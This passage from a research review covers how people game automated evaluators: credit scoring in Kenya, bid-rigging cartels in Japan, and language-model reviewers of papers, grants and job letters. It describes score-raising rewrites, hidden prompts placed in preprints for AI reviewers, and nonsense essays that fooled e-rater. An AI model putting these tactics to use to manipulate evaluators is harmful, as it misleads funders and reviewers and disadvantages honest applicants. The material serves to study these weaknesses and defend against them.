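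The method reduced the accuracy lost by disclosing a rule, but a disclosed robust rule was still about 9% less accurate than a secret ordinary one. The method is more useful to lenders that must explain their decisions, or expect applicants to work out the rule anyway, than to lenders that can actually keep their rule secret, which gain little from it.

Keeping the rule secret worked better here than the theory in the last section might suggest, apparently because participants guessed badly. When they didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction that lost money, whereas 75% went in the direction that earned money when they did know it. Bad guesses may also have done less damage than in the simulated loan market described earlier, because payment rose smoothly with behavior and nobody fell just short of a threshold.

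Participants also had little chance to learn. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the rule for guessing a characteristic later faced a secret rule for the same characteristic. A lender's customers can share what they learn for years, though the fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed only months to learn.

Many companies deal with gaming by refitting their rule whenever it stops working. Each refit corrects for the last trick but gives people a reason to try another. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this process using the costs they had measured. The ordinary method came close to the robust rule after about four rounds of refitting, but then it got worse again. When the task was to predict intelligence, it eventually did worse than it would have without any refitting.

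### How much to make of the Kenyan result

The gain is probably larger than it would be for a typical scoring problem. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them, as they explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The choice between the rules can't matter much where they barely differ.

Another worry is that the researchers used some of the same people to measure costs and to test the rules. When they left out anyone they had earlier rewarded for a behavior in the rule being tested, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was about the same, at 12%. Server trouble also kept many people from uploading data in the first two weeks of the final phase, and a later failure forced the researchers to discard a week of data. They set the rules using preliminary cost estimates, but they later calculated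 that the median rule still captured 90% of the available improvement.

The model correctly predicted that the robust rule would have a smaller error than the disclosed ordinary rule, but it overestimated the difference. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that an evaluator may not need precise cost estimates, as long as it avoids rules that are especially easy to game.

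Rough estimates of the costs may be enough in some cases. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers but also some experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a simulation, a rule for income based on these guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement from using measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made practically no difference.

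The experiment compared only linear rules. It does not show whether more flexible models, such as neural networks, would gain as much from the same correction, or how to calculate it for them.

### Near-ties in Japanese tenders

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, studied firms with much more at stake. They wrote to Japanese construction firms to tell them that their bids looked rigged, then watched how the firms bid in the scoring auctions of the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation. The average maximum price for a contract in these auctions was about 128 million yen, or $1.3 million.

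The main test uses tenders in which the two best scores were almost equal. A competing firm doesn't know its rivals' bids, so in a near-tie it should be just ahead about as often as just behind. If it were usually just behind, it could win many more contracts by lowering its price slightly, at almost no cost per contract. Firms also can't all be just ahead most of the time, because each near-tie has a loser.

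To put this formally, let D(s) be a firm's chance of winning with a score of s, and let ε be a small margin. If the best rival's score is within ε of s, the firm's chance of winning is

[D(s) − D(s − ε)] / [D(s + ε) − D(s − ε)].

The numerator is the chance that the best rival comes in just below s, and the denominator is the chance that it comes in just below or just above s. Kawai and Nakabayashi prove that under competition this ratio is close to one half, on average, when ε is small. Each firm then appears about equally often among the narrow winners and the narrow losers, so the two groups should have the same average price, even if some firms are much better than others.

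A cartel can easily break this pattern. Suppose it wants firm A, with 150 quality points, to win a contract for 94 million yen. Firm B has 156 points and would win at the same price, so it bids 98 million to make sure it loses. B then scores 1.592 points per million yen against A's 1.596, a close result even though B's price is 4% higher. If cartels often do this, narrow losers will have higher prices than narrow winners.

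A companion test compares the score of the firm with the lowest price to the scores of firms that bid just above it. Under competition, these scores should be equal on average. In a cartel, weak firms that are supposed to lose often bid slightly more than a strong designated winner, perhaps out of caution, and so end up with much lower scores.

Kawai and Nakabayashi illustrate both tests with Nippo, a large paving company that the authorities prosecuted for bid-rigging on highway contracts. News reports suggested it might also have colluded on the ministry's contracts. In the ministry's tenders before the investigation, narrow losers' prices were 3.7% higher than the winner's. Afterward, the gap was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

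### From 4,000 firms to 240

The researchers applied both tests to just over 4,000 firms, using tenders from April 2015 to March 2017. At the 5% significance level, 1,143 firms failed at least one test. But when a test covers thousands of firms, many honest ones will fail by chance, and a high test statistic did not always go with a convincing pattern. They therefore looked at a chart of each firm's bids and kept only the 240 firms that seemed clearly suspicious.

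They acknowledge that this choice was somewhat subjective and that some of the 240 firms may be innocent. They estimate that about 2% would have been false positives if they had taken the 240 firms with the highest test statistics, and argue that their own selection should do at least as well, as long as judging the charts by eye was no worse at weeding out innocent firms. The firms that got a letter were then chosen at random from the 240, so the selection doesn't bias the comparison that followed. But the results apply to firms that looked unusually suspicious, not to bidders in general.

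Firms that bid on the same contracts can affect one another, so the researchers sorted the 240 firms into 26 groups that rarely bid against each other. They matched the groups into 13 pairs by location, type of work and size, and randomly chose one group from each pair. In February 2019, they mailed letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups and none to the other 133.

In each letter, the researchers used Nippo's charts to explain both tests, then showed the firm its own charts and pointed out the similarity. They listed the tenders used in the analysis and asked whether such tests could help the firm obey competition law. About 32% of firms replied. The researchers had no power to punish anyone, and the letters were sent without publicity.

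### What the firms changed

The letters seem to have made the main test much less effective. For firms that had originally failed the test, this table shows how much higher narrow losers' prices were than winners'. The t-statistic in brackets measures how clearly the gap differs from zero, and values above about 2 usually count as clear.

| | Before the letters | After the letters |
|---|---|---|
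| Firms that got a letter | 2.0% (3.54) | 0.3% (0.78) |
| Firms that did not | 1.9% (3.78) | 1.4% (3.77) |

To check whether this could be chance, Kawai and Nakabayashi recalculated the difference for all 704 ways their design could have assigned the letters. The actual drop among firms with letters, relative to the others, was more extreme than in 95.2% of them. This evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, since the test counts only differences in the expected direction, and counting equally large differences in either direction would roughly double the probability of such a result by chance, to about 10%.

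Results on the companion test changed in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker. Among firms with letters that had failed it, the gap in scores shrank from 3% to 0.1%. The gap also shrank among the others, from 2.4% to 1.5%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. For both tests together, about 6% of the possible assignments gave a more extreme result.

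Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the secret maximum price, and the quality of winning proposals did not noticeably change. If the firms had started to compete, prices should have dropped, as they usually do when a cartel breaks up. After the letters, however, losing firms more often bid above the maximum price, which made their bids invalid. This increase was larger than in about 96% of the possible assignments.

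Suppose the maximum price in the invented example is 100 million yen, and B bids 101 million instead of 98 million. B's bid is then invalid, so the ministry gives it the lowest possible quality, 100 points, or doesn't record its quality. B's score falls from 1.592 to at most 0.99, so the tender no longer looks like a near-tie between A and B, and the test ignores it. A still wins at 94 million, and the public pays as much as before.

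Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that a cartel had few other ways to pass the main test. Firms can't easily change their quality quickly, so they had to either lower the winning bid, which costs money, or raise the losing bids. But bidding too high to win has much the same effect as not bidding, and authorities have long treated it as a warning sign when qualified firms stay out of tenders. The cartels therefore became easier to detect with one screen when they avoided another. A buyer that combines screens can make collusion riskier or less profitable, even if cartels learn to pass each one separately.

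The evidence that the firms kept colluding is indirect, because nobody outside the firms saw what they agreed. Still, it is hard to explain why honest competitors would respond to such a letter by submitting more bids that could not win. By contrast, in two financial scandals that Kawai and Nakabayashi discuss, dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange and banks reporting the LIBOR interest rate changed their behavior soon after newspapers exposed them. The construction firms may have learned from a private letter how to hide, without coming to fear getting caught.

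### Writing for an AI judge

The Kenyan and Japanese experiments tested how people respond when they learn how a rule works. People may also act differently just because they know that a machine will judge them. To isolate this effect, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told about half the workers that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would.

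All the workers knew that the grader would look for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate. They received an $8 fee, plus a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% of their group for that photograph. Workers competed only with others who had the same kind of grader, so it made no difference whether they expected ChatGPT to be stricter or more lenient. Graduate students and ChatGPT then both graded every caption, whichever grader the workers expected.

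| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from humans (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time and were about twice as likely to paste in text. ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades, but human graders gave them slightly higher ones. Almog and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to length. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the human grade and 0.5 to ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer, which added about 0.2 points to the human grade and 0.1 to ChatGPT's. At equal length, captions written for a human scored higher, by roughly 0.1 points with human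 graders and 0.4 with ChatGPT.

Whether quality fell depends on whether that adjustment is fair. It is fair if the extra words were padding, but if they described the photograph in more detail, they were part of the quality, and removing their effect makes the ChatGPT group look worse than it was. An employer that cares about the finished caption can use the human graders' unadjusted averages, which show no loss.

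Pasting doesn't explain the lower adjusted grades, because human graders gave captions with pasted text higher grades. Pasting is also an imperfect sign of AI use, since someone can paste their own notes or type out an answer from ChatGPT. When the researchers asked workers whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 said yes. When they offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-written, 29 predicted that it would. Those 29 included half of the 26 people who pasted text in nearly every round.

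Workers may have felt more comfortable using outside help when no person would see the result. Almog and colleagues cite separate research in which people assessing applications to an NGO marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, without being told to. Pride may also matter, since workers with a human grader said a high grade would please them more than those without one did (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale).

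The workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them did not game it successfully. Although they knew the criteria, ChatGPT gave them lower grades than it gave people who were writing for a human. So a funder that announces an AI evaluator may get different submissions even if nobody has found a weakness in it, perhaps partly because applicants care less about the reader. Institutions might accept this because of the savings. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, not counting a day spent on the software, and $6,480 with the graduate students.

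### Larger stakes and more time

Applicants for a grant or a public contract usually have more to gain, and more time to learn what the evaluator rewards, than the people in Kenya or the online workers. The experiments differ in how closely they match those conditions.

| | Kenya | Japan | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responded | Recruited phone users | Construction firms | Online workers |
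| What they could gain | Up to about $10 a week | Contracts worth about $1.3 million on average | Up to $20 in bonuses |
| What they learned | Sometimes the full rule | How the tests worked and why they had failed | Who would grade them, and the criteria |
| Measure of the truth | Known characteristics | None, only signs of collusion | Human and AI grades |

In the Kenyan model, a reward ten times as large produces ten times as much gaming, but Björkegren and colleagues could check this only for small payments. With a research career at stake, an applicant can hire a consultant or test many versions of a proposal, and gaming that was too much trouble for $10 becomes worthwhile. The comparison between the two rules may hold at higher stakes better than the size of the errors, because it depends mainly on which features are easiest to change.

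The captioning result is harder to extend to applications with higher stakes. A worker who finds it less satisfying to impress a machine may put in less effort when only a dollar is at stake, but a scientist who needs a grant to keep a laboratory open probably won't. Higher stakes do, however, give applicants more reason to use outside tools.

The Japanese experiment comes closest to real conditions, since the contracts were real and the firms chose their own response. But members of a cartel can coordinate, whereas people competing for the same grant usually act alone. The letters also showed each firm its own suspicious pattern, which is more than most applicants learn about a screen. Rejected applicants who receive detailed feedback are closer to the firms' situation than those who are told only the result.

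To copy the Kenyan method, a funder would first have to measure manipulation costs among its own applicants. It would not need to follow the same people for months. When the researchers used only one randomly chosen week of rewards per person, they got almost the same costs on average over many repetitions, though single estimates were noisier. But the funder would have to randomly vary what it rewards, so two similar proposals might get different scores, which would be hard to defend when a grant depends on the score. It could experiment on practice applications instead, but the stakes would be lower.

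A language model has no fixed list of features to reweight, so the funder using one would also have to find out which changes to a text affect the score.

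## Tests that give altered submissions to language-model evaluators

One way to find out is a perturbation test, in which the same evaluator scores an original submission x and a version x′ that differs in one respect. If s is the score, the effect of the change is the average of

s(x′) − s(x)

over many submissions. A language model can score the same text differently each time it reads it, so careful testers collect several scores for each version and average them.

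Researchers either reword a submission without changing its substance, which should hardly affect the score, or damage the substance while keeping the writing the same, which should lower it. The results suggest that language-model evaluators often score partly on style, tend to give higher scores to prose from certain models, and often give the same score when part of the substance is missing or wrong.

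Most of these tests use scientific papers, because thousands are public and some conferences publish the papers they reject. Grant proposals and bids are usually confidential.

### Style

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only each paper's abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main sample was 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. Software reworded each abstract in three ways, ranging from strict paraphrase to exaggeration, and searched for versions that scored well. A paper counted as a success if at least one kind of rewording raised its average rating over eight reviews by a statistically significant amount.

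About 38% of the papers succeeded. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale when the evaluator was Gemini 3 Flash, and by 0.88 when it was GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages exclude the papers that didn't succeed, so the gain across all papers was smaller. Luck also accounts for some of the successes, because with three tries at a 5% significance level, up to 15% of papers could succeed even if rewording had no effect. That is less than half of the 38% that did.

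The evaluators' ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than their ratings for presentation, although the experiments were the same. Rewording worked on more than half of the papers that the evaluator had clearly rejected, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. This is a problem for triage, where a clear rejection by software may be the only assessment a submission gets. The effect was weaker for 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, whose abstracts made up only about 1.5% of the text. The most effective kind of rewording worked on four of them with Gemini and on one with GPT.

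A simpler method is to have a language model rewrite the whole paper once. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, did this with 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They tried 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and evaluator, and scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Scores rose significantly in nearly every combination, so the gains weren't limited to the one set of instructions, out of four, that went beyond style and told the rewriting model to try to subvert the evaluator. The rewriting mostly changed style, though it also added some interpretations that the papers' results didn't support.

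Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, got larger gains by having software revise papers over several rounds using the evaluator's comments. They used more than 500 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The software could change how a paper described and interpreted its work, but not its experiments, figures, equations or numbers. Ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points across three evaluators, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Unlike the 1.31 points for reworded abstracts, this average includes papers that gained little or nothing.

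On a smaller set of papers, Yang and colleagues compared their method with three others, including the single rewrite that Baumann and colleagues used. The table shows the average gain in points.

| Kind of revision | Claude Sonnet 4 as evaluator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewording of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper, not aimed at gaming | 0.90 | 0.55 |
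| Repeated revision of the whole paper, aimed at the score | 1.53 | 1.02 |

Ordinary revision in response to the evaluator's comments produced more than half the gain that deliberate gaming did. A funder could hardly punish applicants for ordinary revision without a way to distinguish it from gaming.

Changing how a paper interpreted its results raised its score more than polishing its sentences did. Emphasizing a paper's strengths was also more reliable than explaining away its weaknesses. The latter made the evaluator's criticism harsher in almost a third of rounds. One paper that tested five methods on only two datasets rose from 3 to 6 points without any new experiments. Real gaps in a paper's experiments still limited its score, which usually leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

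These edits are visible to every reader, and Yang and colleagues argue that they break no current conference rules. By contrast, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that a July 2025 audit found 18 preprints with hidden text addressed to AI reviewers.

### Which kinds of style matter

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments on style. Two language models rewrote 120 ICLR papers, changing six aspects of the writing one at a time, in either direction, while trying to preserve the content. Five models, including one of the two rewriters, scored the results. The table shows the average change in overall rating from the original paper.

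| Aspect of the writing | Bolder or more elaborate | More restrained or simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Complicated language made almost no difference to scores. The evaluators responded mainly to how confidently a paper presented its evidence and claims, and caution about novelty or breadth lowered scores more than boldness raised them. A scientist who is careful not to overstate a finding may therefore score lower than one who is less careful, even if neither is trying to game the evaluator.

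After rewriting, low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. Much of this is probably regression to the mean. Each evaluator read the original only about once under each set of instructions, and a paper that gets a harsh first review by chance will usually get a milder second one. The lowest scores mostly rose even when the rewriting was meant to weaken the papers. Averaging eight reviews per version, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did, removes much of the noise in the scores.

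*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) also found that the effect of altering an abstract depended on its original score, and that altered abstracts often scored lower on average. Rewordings of the same kind could have different effects, so a single fixed test missed weaknesses that a series of varied tests revealed.

### An evaluator that mostly ignored style

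Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got much better results with a system that scores short written answers to a test. The test asks students how they would handle situations such as a team conflict, so spelling and vocabulary are not supposed to affect the score. The researchers altered 545 answers, which had originally averaged 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

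| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Simpler language (from about grade 10 to grade 5) | 3.00 |

The only padding that helped was a stock sentence of the kind test takers memorize, and it helped only a little. Walsh and Ivan didn't test several such sentences together.

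The design of the system may explain why it held up so well. The language model only checks the answer for specific behaviors, such as suggesting a way to resolve a disagreement, and a separate formula, fitted to human ratings, turns the results into a score. But Walsh and Ivan tested no other design, so they can't show that this one was the reason. Both work for the company that runs the test. The test is also mainly for practice, so students have little reason to look for weaknesses in it.

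### Prose from particular models

If many applicants write with language models, an evaluator may also favor some of them because of the model they chose. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV, the letter or both, which produced 414,000 scores.

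When the evaluators saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters from Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and letters from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some models also favored their own letters. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own.

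To see whether this could change who gets an interview, Pagan and colleagues ranked each job's 50 candidates by CV and called the top 25 strong. They gave the strong candidates letters from one model and the rest letters from another. In the worst case, the choice of model pushed 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates out of the top half, on top of the roughly two who would have dropped out anyway because letters and scores vary. Real applicants would rarely split this way, with all the strong ones using the least favored model. But people who can't pay for a good model may well be at a disadvantage, much like the applicants with high manipulation costs in the theoretical models.

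Evaluators may give higher scores to letters from certain models mostly because of their style. Measurable features of the letters, such as how closely they matched the job advertisement and how easy they were to read, accounted for almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as which model had written them. An applicant could therefore get much of the benefit by imitating those features, whichever model they used.

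Evidence on whether evaluators prefer AI prose to human prose is mixed. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which models preferred résumés they had written over human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, GPT evaluators usually raised their scores for rewritten submissions more than Claude did. But GPT models had done all the rewriting, so the GPT evaluators may have favored GPT prose or may just have been more sensitive to rewriting in general.

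*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where AI evaluators gave AI-written papers lower average scores than human-written ones. The two groups differed in content, so the AI-written papers may have scored lower because they were worse.

### Missing substance

An evaluator that rewards style could still be useful if it reliably noticed serious flaws. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether language models notice such flaws by damaging the reasoning in good papers. Some altered versions presented a correlation as cause and effect. Others based a conclusion partly on a result the experiments never produced, or weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. For comparison, they also made harmless changes, such as switching between American and British spelling.

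The planted flaws had no significant effect on the scores, on how positive the reviews were, or on how much the reviews discussed soundness, although a good evaluator should have been more critical of the damaged versions. Wang and colleagues report that the experiment covered 133 papers, with 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones, so the sample was probably big enough for a large effect to show up.

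Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, ran a similar test on six proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. They created 42 flaws, applied them one at a time, and checked whether the resulting reviews criticized them. To keep the proposals confidential, they used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that runs on a single graphics processor.

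They compared three ways of using the model. It reviewed the whole proposal at once, reviewed groups of related sections separately, or played a panel of five reviewers with different priorities. Overall, the reviews detected 21.2% of the flaws, counting partial detections as half. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the reviews clearly identified each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Whole proposal | Section by section | Panel |
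|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 35 | 53 | 32 |
| Budget | 26 | 36 | 25 |
| Timeline | 21 | 27 | 14 |
| Expected impact | 4 | 30 | 4 |
| Team's skills | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Clarity | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The model was best at detecting poor fit with the call, but for those tests Thorne and colleagues had changed the call rather than the proposal. They suspect that the changes stood out because the model had learned in training what such calls usually say.

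The reviews never mentioned unexplained acronyms, perhaps because a language model can often infer what they mean. A human reader may not be able to, but this kind of flaw seldom determines whether a project is worth funding. The results for the team's skills are more worrying, because the model clearly detected the problem at most 11% of the time when the researchers removed or replaced key staff or weakened the evidence that the team could do the work.

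Thorne and colleagues used only six proposals, all from computer scientists at one institution, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other funders. But other evidence suggests the problem isn't limited to small models or grant proposals. Wang and colleagues describe a collection of 91 author-confirmed errors in published papers, and no tested model found more than 21.1% of them.

Evaluators are better at detecting when the substance is missing altogether. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with the wrong questions, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 if both questions tested the same skill, and to 1.69 if they tested different ones. But even in the second case, about two thirds of the answers scored above the minimum.

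Language models can also find real problems that people miss. Wang and colleagues summarize a comparison by Kim and colleagues in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human review, 60.0% to 48.2%, on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. An evaluator can write useful criticisms and still miss the one flaw that would have justified rejecting the proposal.

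### Would human reviewers do better?

None of these studies includes human reviewers' scores for the altered submissions among its main results. The weakness may therefore be specific to the software, or human reviewers may share it. If a bolder abstract would also have raised a human reviewer's score, replacing human reviewers with AI would not create the problem, though it might make it easier to exploit.

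Some studies compared human and AI reviews, but not in a way that answers this question. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of unaltered papers. Thorne and colleagues asked experienced reviewers to judge individual comments, and found that the AI's comments were mostly valid but focused on compliance details, such as data governance, that human reviewers rarely raised. Nobody asked those reviewers to look for the 42 planted flaws, so there is no human detection rate to compare with the 21.2%.

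Style affects human evaluators too. In the captioning experiment described earlier, extra length raised the grades people gave about twice as much as it raised ChatGPT's. Walsh and Ivan cite research in which spelling errors strongly affected human raters, while their own system barely responded to them. People also overlook missing or faulty substance. All the papers in the collection of confirmed errors had been published, so any reviewers either missed the errors or did not prevent publication.

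A model's preference for its own prose has no exact human counterpart, although people may judge a text differently if they think AI wrote it. The bigger difference may be that human reviewers don't all have the same preferences. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out when several people review a paper, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. In their tests, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another, but at only 0.15 with human scores. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a submission is good. An author who finds a trick that works on one model may also be able to use it on many others, but can infer little about one human reviewer's preferences from another's.

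### Defenses

The simplest defense is to tell the evaluator to ignore style. Li, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary instructions with strict instructions to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The strict instructions lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but didn't make the evaluators less sensitive to style. The average gap between the bolder and more restrained versions was 0.27 points under ordinary instructions and 0.34 under strict ones.

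Using several reviewers helps only if they don't all share the same weaknesses. Thorne and colleagues' panel was no better at detecting flaws than a single review, although it took much more computing, probably in part because the same model played all five reviewers. Combining different models is more promising, but abstracts that Li, Zhang and colleagues had optimized for one model often worked on others too. They succeeded less often on the other models, but the gains were about as large when they did. Pagan and colleagues found that evaluators agreed much less about which model wrote best once they could also see the CV. Averaging their scores might then cancel out some of their preferences, but not the ones they all share.

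In Thorne and colleagues' test, having the model review a proposal section by section, rather than all at once, raised the average detection score from 17% to 29%. It also made scores more consistent, with about half of the variation between them reflecting real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% when the model read everything at once. Some of the gain in detection may have come from the section-by-section reviews containing more criticism, since more criticism will hit more flaws by chance. However, greater harshness alone would not make the scores more consistent.

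Developers can also train an evaluator on examples of manipulation, a method called adversarial training. Wang and colleagues describe a system called SafeReview that faces increasingly strong attacks during training. It preserved the ranking of papers better than a system trained on a fixed set of attacks, at least against the attackers in the experiment. Another defense, which asked a model to look for concealed instructions, caught many of them at first but became less effective once attackers adapted to it. These results provide little evidence about defenses against ordinary rewording, which may contain nothing suspicious.

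The most useful approach may be to give the evaluator evidence that is harder to change than prose. Adding a CV cut the largest advantage from the choice of writing model by almost three quarters. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which access to code, logs and records of how the experiments ran raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. These results fit the theory of strategic classification, in which an evaluator should give more weight to features that take more effort to change. But a funder would need a way to verify the evidence, because applicants can also use AI to write a false CV or invent a log.

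### From test software to applicants

The newest evaluators in these tests were probably less capable than the best models available by the end of 2026, and many were smaller, cheaper models. Stronger models may be harder to game. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the score gap between bolder and more restrained versions of a submission averaged 0.12 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.34 for the cheaper GPT-5 mini under ordinary instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 often gave submissions lower scores after rewriting, even when the rewriting was meant to help. Results for cheap models are still relevant because a funder with thousands of submissions may prefer to use one.

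No applicants took part in these tests. Software rewrote the submissions, often with unlimited access to the evaluator, which a funder would be unlikely to allow. Applicants would usually have to practice on another model, and their changes might not work on the funder's. But applicants also know their own work and could combine several kinds of changes, so gaming could be more effective than the tests show.

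Altering a paper cost little. Baumann and colleagues spent about $0.25 on each paper, and Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about $1 and took five minutes. This is close to the theoretical models' case where gaming is nearly free. Spending more may still buy an advantage. Li, Zhang and colleagues raised the budget for one paper about 17-fold and gained roughly one more point.

The tests imposed no penalties, so their results don't reflect the risk of being caught. Better wording carries little risk because it looks like ordinary editing. Exaggeration is riskier because an expert may later compare the claims with the evidence, and applicants are responsible for any false claims a model adds. Applicants who expect an expert to read the proposal after the software scores it may therefore choose milder changes than the ones that scored best in the tests.

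An average gain also doesn't show how much harm gaming would do if everyone tried it. If every proposal gained 0.45 points, the same projects would get funded. As in the Kenyan experiment, the harm comes from some applicants gaining more than others, whether because they have better tools, write more boldly or are more willing to exaggerate.

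## Machine-scored writing and speaking tests

People applying for university places and visas have faced automated scorers for almost twenty years. Most of the evidence concerns two test providers. ETS (Educational Testing Service) runs the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, and TOEFL, an English test. Pearson, an education company, runs PTE Academic, an English test that many people take to qualify for permanent residency in Australia. The providers also did most of the research, because they hold the essays. Both have an interest in showing that their scores are trustworthy.

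### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

ETS's essay-scoring engine, e-rater, measures about a dozen features of an essay. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list them. They include errors in grammar and spelling, variety of sentences, rarity and length of words, and two features called "organization" and "development". The engine combines them in a linear formula,

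score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each x is the value of a feature and each b is a weight.

Some of the features measure much less than their names suggest. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), the engine measured organization by counting the parts of an essay, roughly its paragraphs, and development by their average length. Multiplying the two gives the length of the essay, so together they rewarded longer essays. Long, rare words also raised the score, whether or not they made sense in the sentence. Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at MIT, is the best-known critic of these engines.

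However, long essays were often good. When ETS was preparing e-rater for the GRE, the engine flagged essays of more than 800 words as too long to score. Most of the flagged essays had no more than 1,000 words, and many of these had received the top score of 6 (74% on one of the test's two tasks). ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

The engine did well on ordinary essays. In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found that its scores on the GRE's opinion essay correlated at 0.79 with a human rater's, compared with 0.74 between two human raters.

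### Essays written to fool the engine

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested an early version of e-rater with 27 volunteers who tried to mislead it. The volunteers included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing specialists. After learning how the engine worked, they wrote 63 essays on GRE topics, aiming for scores higher or lower than the essays deserved. Two trained readers marked the same essays from 1 to 6.

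The volunteers expected 30 of the essays to score too high, and 26 of them did. In eight cases, e-rater's score was at least two points above the readers' average. Only 10 of 24 attempts to get an undeservedly low score worked. Repeating the same paragraphs produced the largest errors, though it lowered scores in the language-model system that Walsh and Ivan tested. Rambling or illogical essays also scored well if they had the right vocabulary and complex sentences.

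On these essays, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's scores correlated at only about 0.4 with theirs. The comparison with the 0.79 above is rough because the engine versions differ, but agreement was clearly much worse when writers had the engine in mind.

A more realistic tactic is to memorize a list of impressive synonyms. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated this by replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

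The same year, Perelman and three students wrote a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. They submitted its essays to a paid practice website where e-rater scored GRE answers. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the score and length of each one. Sorted by length, the 38 essays that received a score look like this:

| Length | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
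|---|---|---|---|
| Under 550 words | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 to 949 words | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 950 to 998 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

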